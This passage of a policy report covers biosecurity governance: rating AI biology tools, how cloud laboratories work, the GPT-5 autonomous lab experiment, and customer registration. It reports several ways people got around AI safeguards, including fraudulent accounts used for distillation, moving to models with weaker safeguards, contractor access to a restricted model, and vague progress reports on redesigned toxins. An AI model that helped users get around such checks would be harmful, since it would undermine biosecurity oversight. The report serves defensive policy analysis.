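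Carter and Butchello respond with a provisional way to rate tools. They use a rubric that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025, and list possible misuses for eight types of tool. Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) presents these tools as a different kind of threat from chatbots, which is a good reason not to borrow the chatbots' risk categories. But Carter and Butchello admit that there are no established best practices for assigning levels, and that a full assessment requires expertise in weapons development and attackers' motives, which many developers don't have. Two laboratories could therefore rate similar tools differently.

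Feldman and colleagues argue that software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, but that a model's host can still decide whether to trust the person making the protein. This only partly answers the objection, because their scheme demands more from institutions as a model's risk increases, so someone still has to rate the model.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat their data levels as hypotheses to test. Their board would turn the levels into specific rules about which virus families, properties and quantities of data need controls. A scientist could apply these rules without guessing how an attacker might think, but the board would need good evidence to write them.

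Rivera's objection is strongest against checks on large numbers of medium-risk tools, where experts could easily disagree about the rating. It is weaker at the top of the scale, where a model that combines dangerous pathogens' genomes with new laboratory results on their variants seems risky enough to justify checks before the threat models are complete. A wrong rating at level 2 would do limited harm, because people can use the tool freely through an API and need little more than an email address and an affiliation to download it.

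The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Rivera expects riskier tools fairly soon and wants the Energy Department's national laboratories to build computing facilities that could host them under tiered access. This would relieve academic developers of much of the cost. Rivera also wants federal agencies to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to define which abilities should cause concern. If they produced such a list, hosts could use it to decide when to require registration.

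## How do cloud laboratories work, and what rules could govern their customers?

A cloud laboratory can turn a design from an AI model into a physical experiment, and its operator may be the last company to deal with the customer before that happens. Operators ask customers who they are, and some also screen the experiments. But the main laws that apply to these laboratories regulate particular pathogens, exports and DNA sequences, not ordering laboratory work. Few cloud laboratories sell to outsiders, and people still do more of the work than the name suggests.

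### From account to results

A researcher at a small drug company without robots of its own might use a cloud laboratory to compare hundreds of recipes for making a protein. Customers like her usually start by opening an account and giving their personal details, affiliation and a way to pay, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025). All three work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms control.

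A new customer will probably also have to talk to the provider's staff. Contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main providers, reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and staff usually help new customers adapt their methods to the machines. These conversations give the provider several chances to notice a customer who can't explain what she wants.

She then specifies each step in software, including volumes, temperatures and times. Emerald has its own Symbolic Lab Language for this. According to AWS, which provides Emerald's computing, a customer can repeat an experiment with identical settings by rerunning a few lines of code. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), a Boston biotechnology company, launched its Cloud Lab in March with an AI agent that accepts protocols in ordinary language. The agent assesses whether Ginkgo's instruments can run the protocol and estimates the price. This makes experiments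 easier to request, but the protocol may still need development before the robots can run it.

The researcher may mail her own samples, the laboratory may order the materials she needs from other companies, or it may use its own stock of common chemicals and biological materials.

Robots then do most of the repetitive work. Ginkgo's system consists of carts with robotic arms, linked by magnetic tracks that carry samples from one instrument to the next. Some laboratories rely more on human handling than others. In 2022 The Guardian reported that staff handled materials at Emerald, while at its competitor Strateos conveyor belts and robot arms delivered samples to the instruments. Even in a highly automated laboratory, someone has to prepare chemicals, load supplies and deal with broken equipment.

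The researcher can often follow the results almost as they appear and adjust the experiment while it runs. At the end she downloads the data. Sometimes the laboratory also ships her a physical product, but many customers need only measurements.

After running an experiment, a cloud laboratory's operator has more evidence about the customer than most other suppliers do. The operator has the instructions, materials and results of the whole experiment, whereas a DNA company sees a sequence and an AI company sees a conversation. The operator still doesn't know what the customer did beforehand or will do with the data.

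### Cloud laboratories and their close relatives

Scientists could pay other people to run experiments long before cloud laboratories existed. A contract research organization (CRO) has its own scientists carry out a customer's request. These firms still rely heavily on skilled human labor, according to Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science*. In a cloud laboratory, the customer controls the method through software, and machines carry it out.

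In practice, it can be hard to tell a cloud laboratory from a conventional contract research organization (CRO). Drug Discovery and Development uses sample preparation as a test, since every experiment begins with it. If customers can't control that stage remotely, they don't fully control the method, and the service is in effect a conventional CRO.

Private automated laboratories may use the same robots as cloud laboratories, but only for the owner's employees or selected partners. A drug company that automates its own building has no outside customers to check. Strateos has been moving in this direction, installing its software at clients' sites instead of expanding the laboratories it runs for others.

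Some writers use "self-driving laboratory" to mean a cloud laboratory. Others reserve it for one where an AI system plans an experiment, runs it, analyzes the results and chooses the next one. Brockmann and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of either term.

A rule for cloud laboratories needs to specify which laboratories it covers. If it covered only automated laboratories, a contract research organization (CRO) could do the same work by hand without checking its customers. The CRO might also be able to do more unusual work, because people adapt to new methods more easily than machines do. A rule for anyone who runs biological experiments for outside customers would close this gap, but it would cover many more companies. It could reasonably exclude private laboratories with no outside customers.

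### How many are there?

RAND, a policy research organization, identified 15 cloud laboratory organizations worldwide in *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*, published in April 2025. Most of these organizations appear to run internal platforms that an ordinary scientist or start-up couldn't use. Brockmann and colleagues trace the first cloud laboratories to the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore.

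In a November 2024 RAND commentary, Lee and Del Castello argued that cloud laboratories should standardize robust biosecurity measures. Brockmann and colleagues cite the commentary as evidence that at least some providers had begun screening the types of experiments customers order. But they consider screening limited and doubt it would deter a determined customer who could hide their identity and intentions.

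In a 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security warned that cloud laboratories could let people develop weapons components secretly, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). The department also noted that getting access to laboratory facilities was still an obstacle.

The cloud laboratory industry is much smaller than public discussion sometimes suggests. In a 2026 podcast, the writer Rob Reid claimed there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories. Skeptics say that only a handful, mainly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo, sell a general service to scientists, and that Emerald and Ginkgo seem to have few customers. A few more specialized firms, such as Arctoris, also call themselves cloud laboratories.

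RAND's count of 15 is compatible with the skeptics' count of a handful, because RAND includes internal platforms and the skeptics don't. The smaller count matters more for customer checks, since internal platforms have no outside customers to check. With so few providers, a regulator could talk to every major one individually, which would be impossible with the users of an AI model.

The skeptics also think people exaggerate what these laboratories can do. In *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation*, Emerald Cloud Lab claims to have more than 150 instruments and to start experiments within 24 hours of submission. Ginkgo claims over 70. These are large collections, but their size is a poor guide to which complete experiments a customer can run. Brockmann and colleagues report that some techniques still have no suitable robots, and that remote monitoring can't replace a scientist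 who watches the experiment in person and catches mistakes early. Customers also need laboratory experience to set sensible goals and anticipate what could go wrong.

A cloud laboratory could help someone trying to make a weapon mainly with development and testing. Brockmann and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production without being detected. Turning an agent into a weapon would still be an obstacle. A state with little laboratory capacity could gain more than a small group, because it would have the people and facilities for the remaining stages.

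Automation has progressed, though. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described Transcriptic, which later became Strateos, as a 40-person company whose robots worked in enclosures about the size of a parking space. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some researchers kept working by sending experiments to cloud laboratories, according to Mint's *Autonomous AI labs promise illness cures but could spawn lethal stuff too*. Ginkgo now plans to move all its research services onto its automated laboratory in Boston and retire its traditional benches. Carnegie Mellon University has a cloud laboratory based on Emerald's platform, so some academic scientists may be able to use one without a large commercial contract.

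### What GPT-5 did, and what people did

In the best-known example of an AI model directing a cloud laboratory, OpenAI and Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The mixture has many ingredients, so there are far too many possible recipes to test by hand. The test protein was green fluorescent protein, which laboratories commonly use because it is easy to measure.

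Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of up to 78 recipes, and software checked that each plate used available ingredients in permitted amounts. Ginkgo's machines mixed and incubated the reactions, then measured the protein. GPT-5 analyzed the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next batch.

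Over six months, GPT-5 completed six rounds with 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project, including other tests, covered about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. OpenAI uses these larger totals to describe the six rounds.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best earlier published result. These figures include the cell extract, the DNA and the other ingredients, known as reagents. The cost of the reagents alone fell from $60 to $26 per gram. The new recipe also produced 27 percent more protein per liter.

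This is a real improvement, but the comparison has limits. Smith and colleagues calculated the earlier cost from another team's published results, using the same ingredient prices, instead of running both recipes side by side. The $422 figure comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes, because the small wells used for automated screening gave much lower yields. When the researchers tried one of the leading recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six.

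People also did a great deal of the scientific work. Reshma Shetty, a Ginkgo co-founder, told R&D World that humans had conceived the overall direction and objective. Ginkgo's staff then:

- wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots;
- prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials;
- changed chemical solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately;
- bought additional reagents that GPT-5 had suggested; and
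- improved the cell extract and switched to a different DNA template.

Before the fourth round, the researchers also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the earlier team's paper. Performance then jumped, but because they changed so much at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of GPT-5's reasoning from the effect of better materials and information.

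The software checks limited GPT-5 to a fixed list of ingredients, and it had to work within a procedure that people had designed. Smith and colleagues used these limits to keep the experiments practical, but similar limits could prevent an AI agent from ordering something unexpected. The robots still ran two faulty plates, including one whose wells GPT-5 had filled with only two sugars after a mistake converting units. The checks also tested only whether an experiment was possible, not whether the customer should have it done.

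AI agents have a larger role in AutoDNA, a newer laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026). The agents turn ordinary-language requests into molecular biology experiments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People still built the laboratory, prepared reagents, replaced supplies, fixed some equipment and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and Turner notes that the AutoDNA study doesn't measure how much the system would help a novice.

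### Which existing rules apply

A US cloud laboratory needs select agent registration if it holds listed agents, like any other laboratory. The select agent rules are less clear about a remote customer whose commands make a robot handle the agent. They define access as possession or the ability to gain it, which fits a technician in the building better than a customer in another city. The rules do not cover a laboratory that handles only unlisted materials.

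Canada's licensing law would apply to more of these laboratories because it covers a much wider range of organisms. But the license would be for the laboratory's work with the organism, so the operator couldn't use it to judge whether a particular customer had a good reason to order an experiment.

DNA screening rules such as NSTM-6 matter when a cloud laboratory buys or makes DNA for a customer. The screening covers the sequence, not what the laboratory does with the DNA afterwards. It also doesn't help when a customer sends in DNA she already has, unless someone screened it earlier.

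Export controls can apply at more stages of an experiment than either of these systems, but it is often unclear whether they do.

### Why export controls fit badly

Many countries coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 participants that includes every EU member state. It keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The EU's export rules include these lists.

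Export rules are simplest for physical samples. If the researcher mails a listed pathogen to a cloud laboratory in another country, she may need an export license, and the laboratory may need one to send a listed product back. An exporter may also need a license for an unlisted item if it knows, or the authorities have warned it, that the item may be intended for a weapons program. This "catch-all" rule can cover new dangers, but only if someone has information about the customer's intentions.

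Rules on controlled technology are harder to apply to data. Brockmann and colleagues think the instructions for an experiment are unlikely to count as controlled technology, although they could. The results might count if they contain information needed to develop a weapon, but many rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. Most of what a cloud laboratory produces is early-stage research, so it could often qualify for the research exemption. An operator would have to decide case by case, and countries interpret the terms differently.

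Customers usually operate the laboratory through a web page, without downloading its software. Some governments treat this remote use as an export of controlled software, while others don't. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models also raised the question of whether remote use counts as an export.

A government might instead regulate the laboratory's service as technical assistance, which includes training, advice and, in EU law, technical support for development or testing. An automated experiment doesn't fit these definitions easily. The service fits better if the laboratory's staff help design the experiment, because they are then giving the customer advice. A company that offers more help could therefore face more legal duties, even though its staff are more likely to notice a suspicious request.

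Cloud laboratories should make violations easier to investigate, since their computers record every action. But many countries can bring criminal charges only if they show that the exporter intended to break the rules. Intent may be difficult to show when a customer submits code, a robot runs it and nobody at the company gives the experiment much thought. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that officials contact operators in advance and explain their duties, which would make it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know them.

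Even perfect export controls would leave a large gap, because they mainly cover transfers abroad. A customer and a laboratory in the same country can usually work together without an export license. Brockmann and colleagues also want governments to map their cloud laboratories, publish guidance with realistic examples and discuss security standards within the Australia Group. These modest steps would do more to help honest operators than to stop dishonest customers.

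### What dedicated rules could require

Rules specific to cloud laboratories could cover companies that run experiments for outside customers, whether or not an order includes a listed pathogen or crosses a border. Much of what these rules might require already exists in other systems.

| Possible rule for cloud laboratories | Closest existing requirement | What that requirement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
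| Verify the customer and institution | Customer checks by DNA suppliers on the NSTM-6 list | Customers who don't order DNA |
| Review the whole experiment | Federal approval for certain select agent experiments | Most experiments, including those on unlisted agents |
| Check samples received and shipped | Approval for select agent transfers; export licenses | Most unlisted samples sent within a country |
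| Keep logs | Records of select agent work and DNA orders | Experiments outside both systems |
| Report incidents and suspicious requests | Reports of lost or released select agents; reports of flagged DNA orders | Suspicious experiments with ordinary materials |
| Name a person responsible for an AI agent's orders | A Responsible Official for select agents | AI agents, which the role doesn't specifically cover |

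Lee and Del Castello make the most direct case for common checks on customers by calling for standard biosecurity measures. Companies might begin by following the example of DNA suppliers. A major cloud laboratory provider and several automated biology facilities already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose screening protocol includes customer checks. US cloud laboratories also reported at a 2024 National Academies workshop that working with the authorities had helped them better vet customers and secure experiments.

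Brockmann and colleagues are less confident that know-your-customer checks would work. An operator may ask for a business address and a university affiliation but have no good way to confirm them. And if the experiment involves a new agent that isn't on any list, the operator has few warning signs to look for. Brockmann and colleagues expect these checks to hinder small groups more than governments, which can place their projects in respectable institutions.

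Checking a customer's affiliation can still be useful, although it isn't enough on its own. An operator with a few large contracts can call the customer's biosafety officer, confirm the project and compare the answer with the protocol. This would be much harder for a DNA supplier handling thousands of cheap orders, and it could become difficult for cloud laboratories too if they later sell small experiments to many individual customers.

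Reviewers can tell almost nothing about an experiment's purpose from a single step, such as heating a sample or moving liquid between tubes. In *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, Gault (2026) argues that oversight is weaker when reviewers look only at single steps or reagents. At a hackathon, he built a prototype that converts protocols written in different formats, including Emerald's, into a common map of the experiment, then applies rules for biosafety, biosecurity, shipping and other risks.

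This is a sensible approach, but a hackathon prototype is weak evidence that software can do this reliably. A reviewer would still need to understand why unusual steps belong together. Review should also continue after approval, because customers can often change an experiment while it is running. Small changes to temperature or volume could go ahead automatically, but a new organism or goal would need another review.

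Brockmann and colleagues' account of export controls suggests that operators should check materials when any samples enter the laboratory and when any products leave it. A dedicated rule could require customers to declare what they send and operators to confirm the identity of higher-risk samples before using them. It could also allow products to go only to the verified institution or another approved recipient.

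Testing every tube would be slow and expensive, and some customers send hundreds of similar samples. Operators could test more often when a customer's declaration is incomplete or a biological material could reproduce. They should also check outgoing shipments, because an experiment can turn ordinary materials into something more hazardous.

**Logs and incident reports.** Record keeping should be relatively cheap because operators already need detailed records to make experiments repeatable. Emerald records measurements such as temperature, weight and volume for every operation, according to AWS. Brockmann and colleagues note that these records could serve as evidence in an investigation. A rule would mainly need to specify how long operators must keep the records and who may see them.

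Customers will want strict limits on who can see their protocols, which may contain valuable trade secrets. Emerald encrypts its stored production data, according to The Analytical Scientist. Encryption protects the data from thieves, but the operator still needs to understand each protocol well enough to judge its risks. Inspectors could check records of flagged experiments and a sample of others without collecting every customer's data in a government database.

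Brockmann and colleagues also see value in companies voluntarily reporting suspicious inquiries to the authorities. A binding rule could go further and require reports of missing samples, stolen accounts and experiments that differ seriously from what the customer declared. It should also cover orders that the operator refused, since a rejected customer may approach another provider. Reports based on suspicion alone would need careful handling, because an unusual experiment can be original research.

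Governments may not need a separate law to start using these rules. Defense agencies have funded cloud laboratories and bought their services, so they could require customer checks in their contracts. Hopkins recommends similar purchasing requirements for DNA screening, along with international technical standards and a larger industry of independent screeners. The same approach could give cloud laboratories a common minimum standard, but, as with DNA, private customers could still use a provider without government contracts.

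### When an AI agent places the order

An identity check on an AI agent's account shows who opened it, but that person may not have read the experiment. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Turner warns that safe operation isn't the same as biosecurity. A laboratory could follow every instruction correctly, without spills or broken equipment, and still produce something dangerous.

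One possible rule would require a named person at the customer's institution to take responsibility for everything an AI agent orders, much as the Responsible Official does at a select agent laboratory. This person would approve the purpose, materials and delivery address, and answer the operator's questions. The AI agent would need its own login so that its instructions could be distinguished from a human's in the records.

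The named person should work for the institution that wants the experiment, not for the software company that supplies the agent. Otherwise the operator would have the same problem as an AI company dealing with a reseller.

Requiring this person to approve every instruction would defeat the purpose of automation. GPT-5 designed thousands of recipes in a single round, and nobody could have examined each one carefully. But people at OpenAI and Ginkgo chose the goal and controlled the list of ingredients, and when GPT-5 suggested new reagents, staff decided which ones to buy. A rule could similarly let the agent vary amounts and conditions within an approved experiment, but require the named person to approve any new organism, DNA sequence or shipment.

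## Where would registration fail?

Making a named person answer for an AI agent's orders helps only if the name is real, and AI companies have already found tens of thousands of accounts under false names. Stricter identity checks would reduce that problem. They would do much less to stop a real scientist who decides to cause harm, and they would not affect a model running on someone's own computer. A July 2026 break-in by AI agents involved no outside customer whose identity could have been checked.

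### Accounts in false names

The largest documented frauds come from companies that want to copy a model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading companies forbid outsiders to do it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

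Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter, described by Lawfare, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

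Anthropic has an interest in these claims. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, treats the February figures as allegations and notes that Anthropic used them to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. OpenAI had made similar accusations to Congress earlier in February. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies that it says extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The advisory makes the general pattern more credible, but its summary puts the scale only at "millions" of requests, so it doesn't independently confirm the number of accounts Anthropic reported.

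From April to June, the accounts averaged about 26 exchanges each per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. A company that looked at each account separately could miss most of these accounts. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which should be much easier to notice.

Most of this evidence shows what happens without registration, because Anthropic asks for identity documents only in a few cases. If it asked everyone, a reseller would need a different real person or a convincing forgery for each account, which should cost far more than making up details. Checking everyone's documents wouldn't stop people from lending their names, or prevent the use of accounts stolen from legitimate customers, which Anthropic has also found.

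Anthropic reports that fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programs and start-up programs, and it has tightened verification for all three. If a registration system gives students or researchers an easier way in, fraudsters are most likely to target that route.

Registration would help most after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that supplied its models to dozens of life scientists in countries it doesn't serve. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. If every account belonged to a verified person or business, Anthropic could limit how many accounts each held and recognize someone it had already banned. The US agencies also recommend stronger identity verification and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that show company-scale use, according to Help Net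 Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. That is encouraging for vetting, but the copiers may have found the public models good enough and much easier to reach.

### Borrowed access to a restricted model

A small group of unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's computer environment on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said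 it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

Anthropic had selected the Glasswing organizations individually, but the group did not need to pose as one of them because someone connected to the developer already had access. Registration that covers only customers leaves out contractors, outside testers and the developer's own staff. The select agent rules handle this better because they cover anyone who could get hold of an agent.

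An AI company could do the same by registering every person who can access a restricted model, whoever employs them. It could also tie each sign-in to a physical device, as OpenAI does for its cybersecurity users, and regularly compare use with the list of approved people. The group's continued access suggests that Anthropic or its contractor wasn't making that comparison or was making it too slowly.

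### Verified people who cause harm

Chan and colleagues regard insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring. An insider's documents are real, as were those of the Army microbiologist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. An identity check therefore gives an insider access, and it may make later reviewers less suspicious.

Some of the biology cases in Anthropic's September report are harder to judge. A researcher working in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research program and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic banned these accounts but doesn't claim that the scientists intended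 harm. Their work could contribute to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons.

Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Any of them could have given their true name and employer and an honest account of the project, and a legitimacy check would have found nothing wrong.

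Anthropic concludes that programs for trusted users are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent. The conclusion about programs doesn't follow from these cases. The scientists had jobs, projects and in some cases state support, which is much of the evidence required for trusted access. A program would have rejected them mainly because of their country or institution. That may be the right decision about a military laboratory, but a program using the same test could approve an equally worrying project at a respected university in an allied country.

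The safeguards on ordinary accounts provided some protection that an identity check couldn't. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the bird flu research on its stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. The toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to stop experts working on new compounds.

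The best safeguard against insiders is to approve access for a particular project and a limited time, combined with the monitoring that Feldman and colleagues propose. A host might send unexplained mismatches to the institution's biosafety staff, who know the researcher, and require a second person to approve the riskiest work. A human reviewer could ask about details such as the instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague. Reviewers can do this only if the host keeps some record of what users do, which is why Anthropic considers at least basic data retention necessary.

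### Requests spread over several companies

Someone can also avoid attention by using several suppliers, each of which sees only part of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. At least 25,000 people talked with the personas in two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while other companies' models did other jobs, such as producing the pictures. The instructions given to Claude looked like those for ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

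People may also leave a strict company for a less strict one. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The platform for life scientists likewise sent a competitor requests that Claude had refused.

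*BioTIER* offers a partial remedy, a minimum standard that every developer could adopt. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 test questions. Models should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144. A public tracker shows how frontier models do. If every company's models refused the same narrow set of questions, people couldn't get around one model's refusals by asking another. But a common standard works best for questions that are dangerous on their own, and it can't do much about a harmful project made of ordinary-looking requests.

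Companies would have to compare records to find those projects. In the MIT test of DNA suppliers, each of the 38 companies likewise saw only its own order. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends matching activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

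Companies can share information about fraudulent accounts fairly easily because it reveals little about honest customers. Combining records of a scientist's requests to three companies is much more intrusive and could expose an unpublished discovery. As a compromise, an independent body could give each verified user of restricted tools a code. Companies would report serious concerns under that code without sending the conversations, and the body would alert the companies if several reports concerned the same person. This system would still miss a project in which no single company saw anything worth reporting.

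### Ten offenders among a million users

Even a very accurate check will mostly flag honest people if offenders are rare. Suppose an AI service has 1,000,000 registered users and 10 of them intend serious harm. A check that flags 90 percent of the malicious users and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 9 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones.

The share of flags that are correct is:

(s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

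Here p is the proportion of users who are malicious, s is the proportion of malicious users the check catches, and f is the proportion of honest users it wrongly flags. With p = 0.00001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the probability that a flagged user is malicious is about 0.0009, or 0.09 percent. It is this low because honest users outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

If the service automatically refused everyone the check flagged, it would turn away about 1,100 honest users for each malicious one, and one of the ten malicious users would still get through. People could reasonably disagree about whether preventing a catastrophe justifies this, but few services or governments could defend it to the people refused.

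Human review is more practical but still flawed. At half an hour per case, 10,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working full-time for a year. A large company could afford that once, but repeating it every month with a similar number of new cases would take more than 30 reviewers. Each reviewer would see about 1,100 honest users for every malicious one and could easily fall into the habit of clearing everyone. Reviewers would also have no direct evidence of intent, so some of the nine malicious users would probably persuade them.

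The table shows what happens when the check or the group of people changes.

| Who is checked, and how | Malicious users flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,000,000 users | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| All users, with a tenth of the false alarms | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All users, with a second independent check on those flagged | About 8 | About 100 | 7.5% |
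| 10,000 applicants for restricted tools, including all 10 malicious users | 9 | About 100 | 8% |

Checking only people who apply for restricted tools improves the result about as much as adding a second check with the same accuracy, and 990,000 people don't have to be checked at all. This is a strong argument for narrow registration, but it depends on every malicious user applying. Malicious users who stay on ordinary accounts are never checked, so the safeguards on those accounts have to stop them.

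The second check may also rule out fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because the two checks are unlikely to be independent. A virologist who works on a dangerous pathogen could trigger both for the same innocent reason.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many users of a real AI service intend serious harm. If 100 users were malicious instead of 10, the share of correct flags in the first row would rise to only 0.9 percent. With 10 malicious users, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 111,000 if half the flags were to be correct.

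The response to a flagged user should therefore depend on the evidence. Automatic refusal is reasonable when the check finds a fact, such as a forged passport or a confirmed match with someone on a sanctions list. The FBI's check for select agents mostly looks for such facts. A statistical suspicion should lead to a milder, easily reversed response, such as holding one request while a reviewer asks what it is for.

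Distillation is easier to detect than a person planning an attack alone, because it involves thousands of accounts that behave alike and produce millions of similar requests. A lone attacker might ask a few dozen questions over several months. The companies' success in detecting distillation is therefore weak evidence that they could detect such an attacker.

### Models and machines outside the system

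People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need anyone's approval. How much this weakens registration depends partly on how far these models lag behind restricted ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On an index that combines many tests, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025.

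Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, by six to seven months according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newsletter Interconnects says the gap on Epoch's general index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. It cautions that such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. The tests also use simple standard setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with. None of these figures measures dangerous biological skills specifically.

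Fraudulent accounts may be shortening the delay. Anthropic found in experiments that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index. Anthropic says Z.ai ran a campaign to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the model's performance came from copying.

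For many specialized biology tools, there is no delay. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. Tools with more potential for misuse were no less accessible than the others. Registration could apply only to tools that developers haven't yet released.

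A user rejected under a national system, such as one in the US, could also try a provider in a country that doesn't require registration. But the scientists in Anthropic's cases went to some trouble to use American models when they could have used others openly. They evidently thought the American models were better, so refusing access probably does hinder people. Governments could make switching providers less useful by agreeing on minimum checks or, as Hopkins suggests for DNA, by requiring foreign suppliers to follow them if they want to sell in a large market.

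Privately owned equipment creates a similar gap later in the process. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then correctly assembled pieces of DNA. A laboratory that owns such a robot doesn't need a cloud laboratory, so no cloud operator reviews the experiment. Older benchtop DNA synthesizers also leave a gap, so the best remaining time to check is when new machines and supplies are sold.

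Withdrawing a user's access also doesn't remove what they have already made. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

### What a delay of a few months can buy

A restriction that lasts only four to seven months can still help if people use the time. Project Glasswing depends on its members fixing flaws before a comparable open model appears, so that the open model's users can't exploit them. The benefit also depends on how quickly everyone else installs the fixes.

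DNA screening companies could also use the time to update their software, as they did before the Microsoft team published its results. Developers can learn from a small group of verified users how people might misuse a model, and improve its safeguards before opening it to everyone.

Slower defenses won't be ready in time. The new US policy on DNA screening takes 340 days to phase in, so an open model could match today's best models before the policy takes full effect. Replacing laboratory machines, passing a law or developing a new vaccine usually takes even longer.

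The delay applies separately to each new ability. Developers may always have newer abilities to restrict, so registration could stay useful for years even though every ability it protects eventually becomes freely available. But if one ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, requiring registration for later models won't help once an open model has it. A government that relies on registration should therefore decide in advance how it will use the months it gains.

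### When the developer's own agents cause harm

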